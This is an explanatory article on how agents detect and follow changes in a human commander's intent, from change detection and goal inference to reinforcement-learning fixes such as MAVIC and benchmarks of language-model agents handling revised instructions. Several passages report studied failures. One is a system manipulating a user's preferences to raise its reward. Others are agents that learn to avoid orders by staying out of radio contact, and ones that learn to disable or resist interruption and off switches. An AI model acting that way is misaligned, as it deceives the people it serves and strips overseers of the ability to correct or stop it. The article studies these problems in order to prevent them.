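Waiting for a third view adds about two minutes of delay but makes false alarms five times rarer. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a detector notices a change 60 observations after it happens. A lower threshold would have caught it much sooner but also set off a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations is one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second, but two months for one that takes a reading a day. A commander might give one useful cue a minute, so the drone has to detect a change from very few cues.

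*Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes the classical solution, which assigns one penalty to a false alarm and another to each step of delay after a real change. The policy with the lowest expected total penalty is to announce a change once the probability that one has occurred crosses a threshold, and the penalties determine that threshold.

The drone should therefore weigh the consequences of its next action as much as its estimate. Turning a spare camera towards the school uses almost no resources, so an estimate of 0.30 may be enough. Abandoning a half-searched street could leave someone behind, so at 0.65 the drone would do better to ask the commander. It should stay out of the helicopter corridor regardless of the number of camera views, because an interest in the school is not evidence that the airspace has opened.

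### When the circumstances change and the intent doesn't

The calculation is accurate only if its assumptions about the cues hold. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines an operator's hand movements with their gaze by multiplying the two likelihoods. This assumes that the two sources are independent once the goal is known, and that each moment's observations are independent of earlier ones. A commander who opens three views of the school because the first two were blurred has given only one cue, so the probability should be nearer 0.30 than 0.87.

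People also make mistakes, which an agent could mistake for a change of goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan imperfectly and replan as they go. Its method can infer a person's goal even when their actions include failure and backtracking.

A change in the situation is harder to rule out. Suppose a water alarm has just gone off at the school, so the commander would look there in 70 per cent of minutes even if the aim were unchanged. Three views now raise the probability that the aim has changed only to 0.22, and it would have reached 0.17 without any cues. A drone whose software doesn't know about the alarm would still calculate a probability of 0.87, and would mistake the commander's worry about the school for a new aim.

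*When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) studies the opposite case, where the human's intent stays the same but the robot's plan stops serving it. An operator sends a robot across a map with enemies on it, and mixes three colours on a screen to show how "quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently" (using little fuel) it should travel. If the operator has chosen "stealthily" and an enemy moves towards the path, the path is no longer stealthy, even though the robot is still following it.

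To detect this, the software scales a path's distance, exposure and fuel use so that 0 is the best available and 1 the worst. It then compares these values with the pattern that the operator's choice implies. Slightly simplified, "stealthily" corresponds to (1, 0, 1), which means low exposure regardless of distance and fuel use. A path with values of (0.8, 0.1, 0.7) points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If an approaching enemy raises the exposure to 0.9, the similarity falls to 0.76. When the similarity is below a set threshold, the robot prompts the operator to consider a new path. The measure compares only the proportions between the values, so it would stay the same if distance, exposure and fuel use all doubled together.

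Shaikh and Goodrich call this a "change-in-intent" trigger, which is confusing because the operator's intent hasn't changed. The robot also prompts the operator at regular intervals, and whenever the proposed path would pass an obstacle on the other side. At each prompt, the screen shows the current and proposed paths, and the operator chooses between them. The operator can also pause the robot and put it on a new path at any time.

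The operator's choice of path is also a useful cue. Someone who keeps turning down stealthier paths may no longer care about stealth, and the robot could not have learned that from the map. However, Shaikh and Goodrich had run only their own simulations and were still planning a user study, so they had no evidence yet about when people replan.

### A robot that looks for the switch

Ghose and colleagues directly address changes in the person's goal. They argue that methods based on short histories do badly when different goals share steps, such as chopping vegetables for a salad or a stew. After the person switches goals, only some of the earlier work is still useful.

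In one set of experiments, a person and a robot take turns cooking. The robot knows 30 recipes and many of the possible orders of steps for each. It keeps up to three candidate sequences, each a selection of the person's past actions that fits one recipe. When the person does something new, the robot adds that action to every candidate and checks whether any still fits a recipe. If at least one does, the robot assumes the goal is the same. If none does, as might happen when someone making a salad picks up chocolate, it infers that the goal has changed.

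The robot then works out which earlier actions still count. It discards the least general actions first (those that appear in the fewest recipes) until the remaining actions and the new one fit a single recipe. It can keep several selections, because it isn't yet clear which is right.

Finally, the robot chooses its own action to help reveal the new goal. It looks three actions ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each step, and favours those that would help with many of the recipes still possible. No one can repeat an action, so when the robot does the steps that many recipes share, it leaves the person with more distinctive ones, which Ghose and colleagues call differentiating actions. If the robot has already fetched the bowl and the spoon, for example, the person is more likely to reach for an ingredient that reveals the recipe.

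They tested this on simulated people who began one recipe and finished another, covering all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. Some made no mistakes, and others made mistakes in about 10 per cent of their steps. Another group kept the same recipe throughout. The main comparison was with a method by Jain and Argall that uses a hidden Markov model, as drone A does above. The other two methods, Critical Decision Points and Information Gain Maximization, also try to make the person reveal the goal, but assume it is fixed.

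When the person switched, the new method identified the second recipe sooner than the others, made its last wrong guess earlier and guessed correctly more often. It also added few unnecessary steps to a task that took 28.7 steps on average. When the person never switched, it settled on the right recipe at about the same point as the hidden Markov model, roughly halfway through, so its advantage came from the switches it was designed to handle. But it differs from Jain and Argall's method in how it uses the past and in how actively it tries to get the person to reveal their intent, and the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

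Ghose and colleagues also ran both methods on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon detected the change, and the robot fetched suitable ingredients. The hidden Markov model didn't detect it until the final step. This single demonstration shows that the system runs, but the cook knew what was being tested, so it provides little evidence of how the system would perform with someone who didn't.

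Several of the method's assumptions don't hold in the flooded town. The robot needs a complete list of possible goals, so it could not infer that the commander now wants to find the broken levee unless someone had listed that goal in advance. It also needs to see everything the person does, but drone A sees only part of what the commander is doing. Finally, the method has the cook and the robot take turns, and neither may wait, whereas a commander and several drones all act at once.

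Another weakness of the test for a switch is that it detects a change only when the person's actions no longer fit any candidate goal. Looking at the school fits "search the whole east bank", so the test might never detect that the school had become more important. The hidden Markov model could, because it takes into account how often the commander looks there.

Other methods work without a fixed list of goals. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a language model adds and removes possible goals as a conversation goes on. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with observations of what the person does, and lets the robot ask a question when its uncertainty outweighs the disruption of asking. Across 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot made 4.9 mistakes per session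 without questions. With about two questions per session it made 4.1, or 3.1 with a larger language model. The dialogue-only method made 13.4. But Ghose and colleagues assumed that the person's goal stayed the same throughout, so nobody has shown that this system can follow a change of goal while working without a fixed list. On the real robot, each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computing.

### Could the agent change the intent it is trying to read?

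A robot that acts to learn someone's goal also affects what that person does. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker robot shows itself so that the hider swerves away towards a spot where the routes to different hiding places diverge. The robot then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, the robot caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with about 51 for a robot that simply tried to get closer. The hider's plan was fixed in each game, and the researchers leave changing goals to future work.

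A commander's intent can change in response to what the agents do. Suppose drone A is unsure whether the school is now the aim, so it flies there and sends back video. The commander sees two people at a window and decides the school should come first. The drone's guess is now correct, but partly because the drone acted on it. If it had gone to the clinic instead, the commander might have chosen the clinic.

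This could also result from how the agents are designed, even if nobody intends it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses systems that serve people whose preferences change, partly because of the system itself. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. A system that maximises the total of Bob's scores, each counted as he gives it, will do best by converting him, provided it plans at least three steps ahead. Similarly, a drone team trained to maximise the commander's approval could learn to send pictures that steer the commander towards whichever target is easiest to search.

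One reply is that drawing out a goal is different from changing it. The method of Ghose and colleagues doesn't reward the robot for altering the recipe, and a cook who wants a parfait will probably still want one after the robot has fetched the bowl. That is plausible for cooking, but their simulations couldn't have shown the robot changing a person's goal, because the simulated people chose their second recipe at random, regardless of what the robot did. Drawing out a goal and changing it are also closely related, and Ghose and colleagues cite work by Pandya and colleagues on robots that deliberately guide people towards safer goals.

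Designers could instead have the team serve the commander's original aims, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues show that this can keep people from changing their minds. A system that learned someone's preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist would keep him one, even if he later started to change his mind. A drone team built like this would resist the changes in intent it is supposed to notice. Planning only a short way ahead removes the incentive for some slow forms of influence, but not for faster ones such as clickbait, which brings an immediate benefit but reduces trust later.

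Another option is to measure a system's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. One of the eight objectives they compare forbids any influence. This is too strict for a reconnaissance drone, because its job is to give the commander information that may change the plan.

Military doctrine suggests a different standard, the commander's stated purpose. The team could send whatever best helps to find people trapped by the water, whether or not it changes the commander's priorities. This resembles what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, a single set of preferences that designers treat as correct. Under this standard, the team could not favour the school for being easy to search. But the standard works only while the purpose holds, and a commander may also change the purpose without announcing it.

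Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. Drone A could meet this test by flying to a crossroads between the streets and the school, as long as that didn't slow the search of the streets. Usually it would, a little, and the rule would then keep the drone where it was. All eight objectives either permitted harmful influence or were too cautious to be practical, even in simple examples where the system knew the person's preferences exactly.

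The commander has some protection that Bob lacks, because they know the drones are there to inform them and can compare one drone's pictures with another's. But they can't allow for a probe they don't know about, so if drone A goes to the school partly to find out what the commander wants, it should tell them so when it sends the video.

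## Why do teams trained by reinforcement learning mishandle new orders?

The way a team of drones learned its policies can cause it to ignore a clear order that it is able to carry out. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earned rewards in training, so if orders change during training, the agents learn what tends to happen after each order as well as how to carry it out. The team may then avoid new orders, ignore them, or follow orders nobody has given.

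### Rewards, values and long actions

A reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. Suppose drone A earns 1 point for each minute it spends searching new streets. A drone that considered only the next minute would plan badly, so the training procedure estimates the value of each situation, which is the total reward the drone can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point one minute from now counts as 0.9, and a point two minutes from now as 0.81. If the drone could search new streets forever, the value would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

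The procedure doesn't have to wait for the whole sum. The Bellman update moves the estimate for the current situation *s* towards a target made from the reward *r* and the estimated value of the next situation *s′*:

target = r + γV(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor. For drone A the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so a correct estimate doesn't change. The update saves a lot of time, but an error in the estimated value of one situation spreads to every situation that leads to it.

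Researchers often model a team's task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model specifies the possible situations, each agent's actions and observations, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and a reward that the whole team shares. Each agent chooses its actions based only on its own observations. Drone A may not know which street drone B is searching, even though they share the same reward.

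A mission contains too many small movements for agents to learn each one, so designers group them into macro-actions that last many steps, such as "search this street". Each macro-action has conditions for starting, a low-level policy for carrying it out, and a rule for ending. A new order can arrive partway through, and the training procedure then has to assign a value to a macro-action the agent never finished.

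### How possible orders change the value of the current one

Suppose that in any minute there is a probability of 0.3 that the commander says "Prioritise the school". Drone A is far from the school, so its situation would be worth only 2 under the new order. The ordinary target for searching the streets is now

1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 7.84

The streets are no worse to search than before, and the target would still be 10 if the current order stayed in force. *Macro-Action Based Multi-Agent Instruction Following through Value Cancellation* (Lin, Marchesini and colleagues, 2026) calls this mixing "cross-contamination".

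The figure of 7.84 is a fair forecast of the drone's points, but training on it can produce bad behaviour. If the same chance recurs every minute, repeated updates lower the value of searching to about 4.2. Suppose drone A could also search behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach. It would search at half the speed there and earn 0.5 points a minute, but no order could interrupt it, so the value of searching there would be 5. Training would favour the hill, even though nobody rewarded the drone for avoiding the commander.

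### How MAVIC corrects the update

Lin and colleagues propose a correction called MAVIC (Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance). It changes the reward at the moment when one order, *c*, gives way to another, *c′*:

corrected reward = r − γV(s′, c′) + γV(s′, c)

The ordinary update then adds γV(s′, c′), which cancels the middle term and leaves r + γV(s′, c). For drone A, this is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 whether or not the new order arrives. The last term, the continuation value, is the reward the drone could still have earned under the old order. Without it, the target after a change of order would be 1, as if the search had become worthless. The average target would then fall to 7.3, lower than with no correction.

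During training, the agents carry out their macro-actions until one ends or an order arrives. A new order stops every agent's macro-action, and all of them choose again with the order as an input. The program stores what the agents observed, the orders before and after, and the reward. It later draws batches of these records, applies the correction wherever the order changed, and discounts the correction according to the macro-action's length. It uses the results to train two neural networks for each agent, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses macro-actions. BERT, an older language model, turns the wording of each order into numbers for the networks.

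Lin and colleagues prove that a policy optimal under the corrected rewards is also optimal for each order, as if that order had been in force throughout. The theorem assumes exact values, but the critic only estimates them, and its estimates will be less reliable for orders that rarely come up. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the optimal policy.

They tested MAVIC in three simulated environments, with five training runs for each method. One alternative rewarded the agents for following the current order, without correction. Another kept the same order for a whole practice episode, so that values could not mix. A team that never received orders showed how well the basic task could be done. The base scores below come from tests without orders. Compliance is the share of orders followed in tests where orders arrived at random times.

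| Environment | Measure | MAVIC | No correction | One order per episode | Never given orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Base score | 288 | 271 | 268 | 290 |
| Box pushing | Compliance | 99% | 5% | 6% | – |
| Overcooked | Base score | 122 | 3.6 | 104 | 152 |
| Overcooked | Compliance | 99% | 93% | 99% | – |
| Warehouse | Base score | 439 | 359 | 454 | 474 |
| Warehouse | Compliance | 93% | 92% | 86% | – |

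In box pushing, two robots earn 300 points for moving a large box together, and an order may send them to the small boxes instead. The teams trained by the other two methods nearly always carried on with the large box. (The 99 per cent for MAVIC comes from the paper's discussion, while a results table in the same paper has 50 per cent. Either figure is far above 5.)

Overcooked is a cooking game in which three agents prepare dishes. Some orders forbid using a tomato or a cutting board, and disobeying them incurs a penalty of, for example, 50 points. The uncorrected team learned to avoid both items all the time. Since the dishes required them, it scored almost nothing even when no order was in force. MAVIC avoided this collapse, but learning to follow orders still left its base score 20 per cent below that of the team that never received any.

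In the warehouse, three robots bring tools to workers, and an order changes only which tool a worker needs next. The uncorrected team complied almost as often as MAVIC, and the team that practised one order per episode had a slightly higher base score. Lin and colleagues conclude that the correction matters most when an order conflicts with what the team is usually rewarded for.

These teams were small, the designers had fixed their macro-actions in advance, and every agent received each order immediately. (Lost messages are a separate problem.) MAVIC also tracks only one current order, so in the flooded town, "Prioritise the school" would replace "Stay out of the corridor" unless the reward for every order included a penalty for entering the corridor.

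The trained agents complied at least 99 per cent of the time with three unfamiliar phrases, such as "i will get plate 1". But when Lin and colleagues gave them impossible orders, such as "fly" or "spin around the room", the agents nearly always responded with the same macro-action, whatever the order. A commander who saw the team start moving might think it had understood the order.

### Learning not to avoid the off switch

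Earlier research on interruptions faced much the same problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so an outdoor job earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners want the outdoor boxes more and never meant the rain to be part of the task.

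Orseau and Armstrong define an agent as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it ends up acting as well as if no interruption would ever come again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimates of each action's value. Q-learning, a standard method, uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent doesn't get to take it. Sarsa, another method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If a person stops a robot when it goes outside, Sarsa counts the stop as a result of going outside, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa becomes so if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

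Their proofs require the agent to keep exploring every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. So the agent must ignore some interruptions while it learns, though fewer over time. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a drone that sometimes ignored the stop button near a real helicopter would be dangerous.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a test, in which an agent can take a detour to press a button that disables its own off switch. It classes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as not safely interruptible by default, like Sarsa. MAVIC's actor learns by a policy gradient, and MAVIC's correction works much like the repair to Sarsa, since both replace what happened after the interruption with what would have happened without it. The formula also resembles an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give agents a compensatory reward so that an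 interruption doesn't bias them. But unlike a robot that has been switched off, a team with a new order must also learn to carry it out well.

Making each agent safely interruptible isn't enough for a team. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for driving too close together. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Although Bob never interrupts his own car, it learns from the interruptions to Adam's car to follow too closely. Adam then can't brake even when there is snow on the road.

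Agents avoid this problem if they can see what all the others did, learn a value for each combination of actions, and use a suitable update such as Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions still have the problem. Suppose two agents score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. If a person keeps forcing one of them to switch, the other will learn that its own choice was bad.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling to the agents after each step whether any of them was interrupted, so that they can leave interrupted steps out of their learning. They prove that leaving these steps out introduces no bias of its own when the chance of an interruption depends only on the situation and the agents' actions, not on how the step turns out. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that such a bias was likely. A simulator can easily provide the signal, but the proof assumes that agents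 see the whole situation and keep their values in a table, while drones see only part of it and use neural networks.

### Indifference and preparation

An agent trained to act as though the current order will last has no incentive to resist a new one, but it also has no incentive to prepare for one. Suppose drone A can also search some streets near the school. Searching them yields slightly less, at 0.9 points a minute, but if the commander then says "Prioritise the school", the drone's position will be worth 8 instead of 2.

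| Where drone A searches | Points per minute | Value if the order comes | Value without correction | Value with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the school | 1 | 2 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Behind the hill, out of contact | 0.5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Near the school | 0.9 | 8 | 8.3 | 9 |

With the correction, the drone chooses the streets far from the school. This is a poor choice if the order really has a 0.3 chance of arriving each minute, because the streets near the school would earn about twice as much on average. On these figures, the streets near the school are better once the chance exceeds about 0.02 a minute. Without the correction, the drone would rightly wait near the school. But if those streets had already been searched, the uncorrected calculation would send it behind the hill.

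An indifferent drone also makes no effort to stay in contact. If the streets behind the hill were worth 1.1 points a minute instead of 0.5, their corrected value would be 11, and the drone would go there. It would then miss the order, even though it was not trying to avoid the commander.

Designers could try to keep the benefits of anticipation by choosing rewards so that a team never gains by avoiding an order. They would have to score every order on a common scale, so that a point for searching streets was worth as much to the commander as a point for reaching the school. They would also have to know how often each order would come, because a team that practised with the wrong frequencies would prepare for the wrong orders. The tomato penalty in Overcooked shows how badly a single reward can distort the rest of the task.

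Including preparation in the current order is probably safer, for example "Search the streets, but stay within three minutes of the school and keep in radio contact." Under that order, the agents earn a reward for being ready, and the correction doesn't change that reward. This works only if the commander or the designer can foresee roughly what will be needed. Orseau and Armstrong left open the similar problem of getting an agent to put its work in order before a shutdown it knows will come at 2 a.m. They thought this might need "a completely different solution" from theirs.

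### Too little practice at switching

Some failures have causes other than mixed values. In box pushing, the team that practised one order per episode followed only 6 per cent of orders, even though its values weren't mixed. Lin and colleagues blame unstable training and a lack of variety. For instance, an agent that practises "don't move" only from the start of an episode never learns what to do if that order arrives halfway through another job.

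*DeRail* (2026) found a similar weakness in single robot arms. It tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and changed the instruction while the arm was moving. On one set of tasks, a model called π0.5 completed the new task 90 per cent of the time when the change came at step 10, but only 34 per cent when it came at step 25. On a harder set, no model succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time when the change came latest. The researchers had deleted any movements left over from the old instruction, so these could not have caused the failures.

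This problem has been called trajectory hijacking. In the demonstrations used for training, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to pick it up, so the model may respond to the sight of the bowl instead of the new instruction. Even a model trained on the instruction "remain still" often carried on grasping when given that instruction mid-task, so a commander may not be able to rely on an order to stop.

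The remedy in *DeRail* asks the model what it would do under the new instruction and what it would do under a competing one, such as the old instruction, and then exaggerates the difference:

final action = new action + w × (new action − competing action)

The weight *w* is larger when the arm is close to the path it usually takes for the competing task. This raised π0.5's success on the harder tasks from 6 to 55 per cent for changes at steps 15 to 21, but only from 1 to 14 per cent for later changes. The method also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere and recorded paths for each.

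Teams might also handle new orders better if they practised taking over partway through an episode. Cho, Altundas and Gombolay (2026), in *Interactive Distillation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a "teacher" policy this way in simulated firefighting and combat. Less skilled "student" agents act until a random moment, and then the teacher finishes the episode. The teacher learns to recover from situations it would not have got into by itself. The same technique could be used to train a team under one order until a random moment and then under another, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

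Another approach is to give each objective its own policy. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, consider a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where requests come and go. Each request has a copy of the same policy. The copies bid for control of the robot, and the highest bidder steers it for a fixed number of steps. Bidding reduces a policy's reward, so a policy has a reason to bid high only when control would gain it a lot. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the most to gain from control wins the auction. In the shelter and two Atari games, their method did substantially better than a single policy trained for all objectives.

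When a commander withdraws an objective, the software can delete the policy for that objective, so the robot no longer pursues it. However, the objectives must all be of the same type, such as reaching a place, and the bids reflect the urgency the policies have learned, which may differ from the commander's priorities. The helicopter corridor shouldn't be included in such an auction, because a safety limit must hold even when another objective is more urgent.

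### Doctrine and objectives in military training

Military researchers have mostly used doctrine to help agents learn a good plan, and have paid less attention to changing that plan. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) trained eight simulated soldiers to fight eight others in the video game StarCraft II. The doctrine was envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention at the front while another attacks from the side. In some versions the soldiers only started in these two positions, and in another they followed a fixed manoeuvre before the learned policy took over.

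After ten training runs of each version, teams without doctrine won 70 per cent of their battles on average, and teams with it won between 91 and 100 per cent. Three of the ten teams without doctrine had learned to do almost nothing, so they took few losses but rarely won. The version that won every battle also changed what the enemy could see, so the fairest comparison is 70 per cent against 91, which is not a large difference for ten runs each. The doctrine shaped what the teams learned, but it gave a commander no way to call off the envelopment once the battle had begun.

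*Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to change the objective. Its system, which Airbus developed with the German armed forces, commands up to ten companies in a simulated battle. The system receives the operator's objective as text, and its reward depends on that objective. Training starts with one fixed objective and later combines several at random. The system learned more slowly at first with three priorities than with one, but the extra variety eventually helped.

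The operator can change the objective at any time, for example from moving unseen to destroying the enemy after contact, but Möbius and colleagues report no test in which the priority changed partway through a battle. They compare battles fought under different priorities, such as attacking quickly or keeping losses low. Their system is a single learner that gives commands to scripted companies, so it avoids the difficulties of several agents learning together. It had no practice at switching objectives unless they changed during training battles, in which case its values could mix as they did in Overcooked.

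For fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, Möbius and colleagues suggest changing the simulation as well as the reward. In the flooded town, the equivalent would be a separate check that stops the drones from entering the corridor. This would protect the helicopters whichever order the drones were following, even if they had learned to follow it badly.

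## How well do language-model agents follow changed instructions?

A language-model agent reads a text before each action, and new orders are added to that text without removing the earlier ones. Drone A's text might include "Search the streets", "Stay out of the corridor" and "Prioritise the school", followed by a long record of what the drone has done. If the commander then says "Forget the school", the text contains both that order and "Prioritise the school". Before each action, the model has to work out which orders still apply.

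### Why withdrawn instructions keep their effect

An outdated instruction is still worded as a command. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines the files in which programmers leave standing instructions for coding agents. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" describes the code as it was when a programmer wrote the line, and the line stays the same after the code changes. Claude Code, a popular agent program, introduces the file by telling the model that it must follow the contents exactly.

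In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of withdrawn instructions with a benchmark called IntentFlux. They turned existing tasks, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The user always ends up wanting the original task, so the original marking scheme still works. Some of the withdrawn requirements are decoys, which the researchers kept only if obeying them would change the mark.

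Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted 627 of these tasks at three levels of difficulty. Its mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.419 and then 0.384 as the conversations contained more superseded material. The conversations also grew from an average of 13 turns to 37, which might have caused the drop. To check this, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.5-122B, the whole task at the start and padded the conversation with messages confirming that nothing had changed. On 125 tasks, it scored 0.734 in this padded version, 0.778 when the task came in a single message, and 0.469 in an equally long conversation with changes. Length therefore explains little of the drop. Some of the drop may still come from having to piece together scattered requirements, since the padded version gave them all at once.

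Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, attempted the same 125 tasks. They earned full marks on 58 to 64 per cent when the task came in one message, but on only 18 to 26 per cent in the hardest conversations. They often correctly left out a requirement that the user had deleted. In tasks that required calling software tools, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. A drone making the same mistake might respond to "make it 30 metres" by changing its distance from the buildings instead of its height.

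How well agents follow a changed instruction also depends on the kind of change. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on conversations in which the user added a missing detail, corrected a detail or switched to a related task. On school maths problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent when it received everything in one message. Its score fell to 97 per cent with two corrections, 87.5 per cent with two switches, and 80.5 per cent with two changes of each kind. "Prioritise the school" is more like a correction, while "Stop the search and find where the levee has broken" is a switch. The second order may be harder for an agent to follow, although it is clearer to a person.

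The models fail partly because they lose track of the goal. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 96 per cent of the time after two corrections and 82 per cent after two switches. Results on software repair varied much more between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 86 to 84 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76, but three models scored zero. One of these, GPT-5.1, used up its allowance of tool calls, mostly on searching files.

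### Restating what still applies

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also developed a fix, StateForge, which keeps a list of the active requirements. After each user message, a model updates the list, deleting anything the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. StateForge places the list just before the user's latest message. They compared StateForge with two existing tools that shorten the conversation, using Qwen3.5-122B and medium-difficulty conversations.

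| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| A running summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted history | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |
| The final task in a single message | 0.778 |

Shortening the history helped little, probably because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that compression can instead silently erase important information. For drone A, that could be the corridor limit.

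StateForge's gain of 0.1 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.17, but its list may not be what helped. In a later run with equal computing effort, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference too small to show which works better. The result supports restating the current requirements in some form. Tack and colleagues also found that restating helped on database tasks with switches. Repeating the user's full current intent at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score from 65 to 75 per cent, below the 80 per cent it scored with a single message.

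A commander could therefore say, "School first, then the remaining streets, and stay out of the corridor." This takes a few seconds longer to say than "Prioritise the school", but it repeats the constraint that still applies. The software could draft the restatement for the commander to confirm.

Telling agents that something has changed helps much less than telling them, beside the request itself, to check the documentation. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose conversation contained outdated experience of a software service. They succeeded 46 per cent of the time with no warning and 50 per cent with a notice that the service had been updated. An instruction to check the documentation, placed beside the final request, raised success to 99 per cent. Success fell to 29 per cent when the same instruction was placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).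 The agents followed it during an earlier task but almost never during the final one.

### Interruptions partway through a task

Most of these tests mark an answer at the end of a conversation, but a commander interrupts agents that are already acting. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that interrupts web agents during 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. The researchers recorded how the agent handled the initial request, then replayed the first 60 per cent of its actions, inserted a message and let the agent continue.

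The message could add a requirement, correct a mistake in the request or withdraw an unnecessary requirement. In the comparison runs, the agents never received the message, but the researchers still scored their work against what the user finally wanted. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest of the six models.

| Type of message | Claude Opus 4.5, with message | Without | Mistral Large 3, with message | Without |
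|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% | 22% | 8% |
| Correction | 54% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Withdrawal | 52% | 30% | 19% | 13% |

Agents that missed a correction nearly always failed the task. Missing a withdrawal often did no harm, because an answer can meet an unnecessary requirement and still be right. Agents in the comparison runs never received the complete request, so the table doesn't separate failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the task.

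The success rate rose quickly during the first ten or so actions after the message, then levelled off. When the message added a requirement, Opus 4.5 reached about 50 per cent after ten actions and gained only another five percentage points by the thirtieth. An agent that hasn't adapted within about ten actions probably won't, so a supervisor could use a similar limit to decide when to step in, though the right number would be different for drones.

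The evidence on timing is weaker. Opus 4.5 did better with late messages, succeeding 57 per cent of the time when the message came 80 per cent of the way through, and 47 per cent of the time when it came 20 per cent of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse with late messages. But their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 match each other exactly at three of the four message positions, even on each individual website, which looks like a copying error.

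One example shows how an agent can acknowledge a change without acting on it. A user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, then adds that the journey starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it edits the field and recalculates the route before answering. A commander should therefore check a drone's planned route as well as its reply.

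### Recovery, success and wasted work

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) separately measured whether an agent recovers from a change of goal, whether it succeeds and how much work it wastes. Simulated customers of a bank, an airline and a shop switched goals, for example from checking transactions to disputing one. The study counted how many turns the agent took to acknowledge the new goal, to first use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. It also counted redundant tool calls, mainly exact repeats within three turns.

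Rana and colleagues tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) that are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. They do show why the measures need to be separate. The study counts a change as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer to a human, whether or not it achieves the goal. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92 per cent of the changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79 per cent, yet Claude had the higher success score, 70 against 60 per cent. On the shop tasks, 89 per cent of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant.

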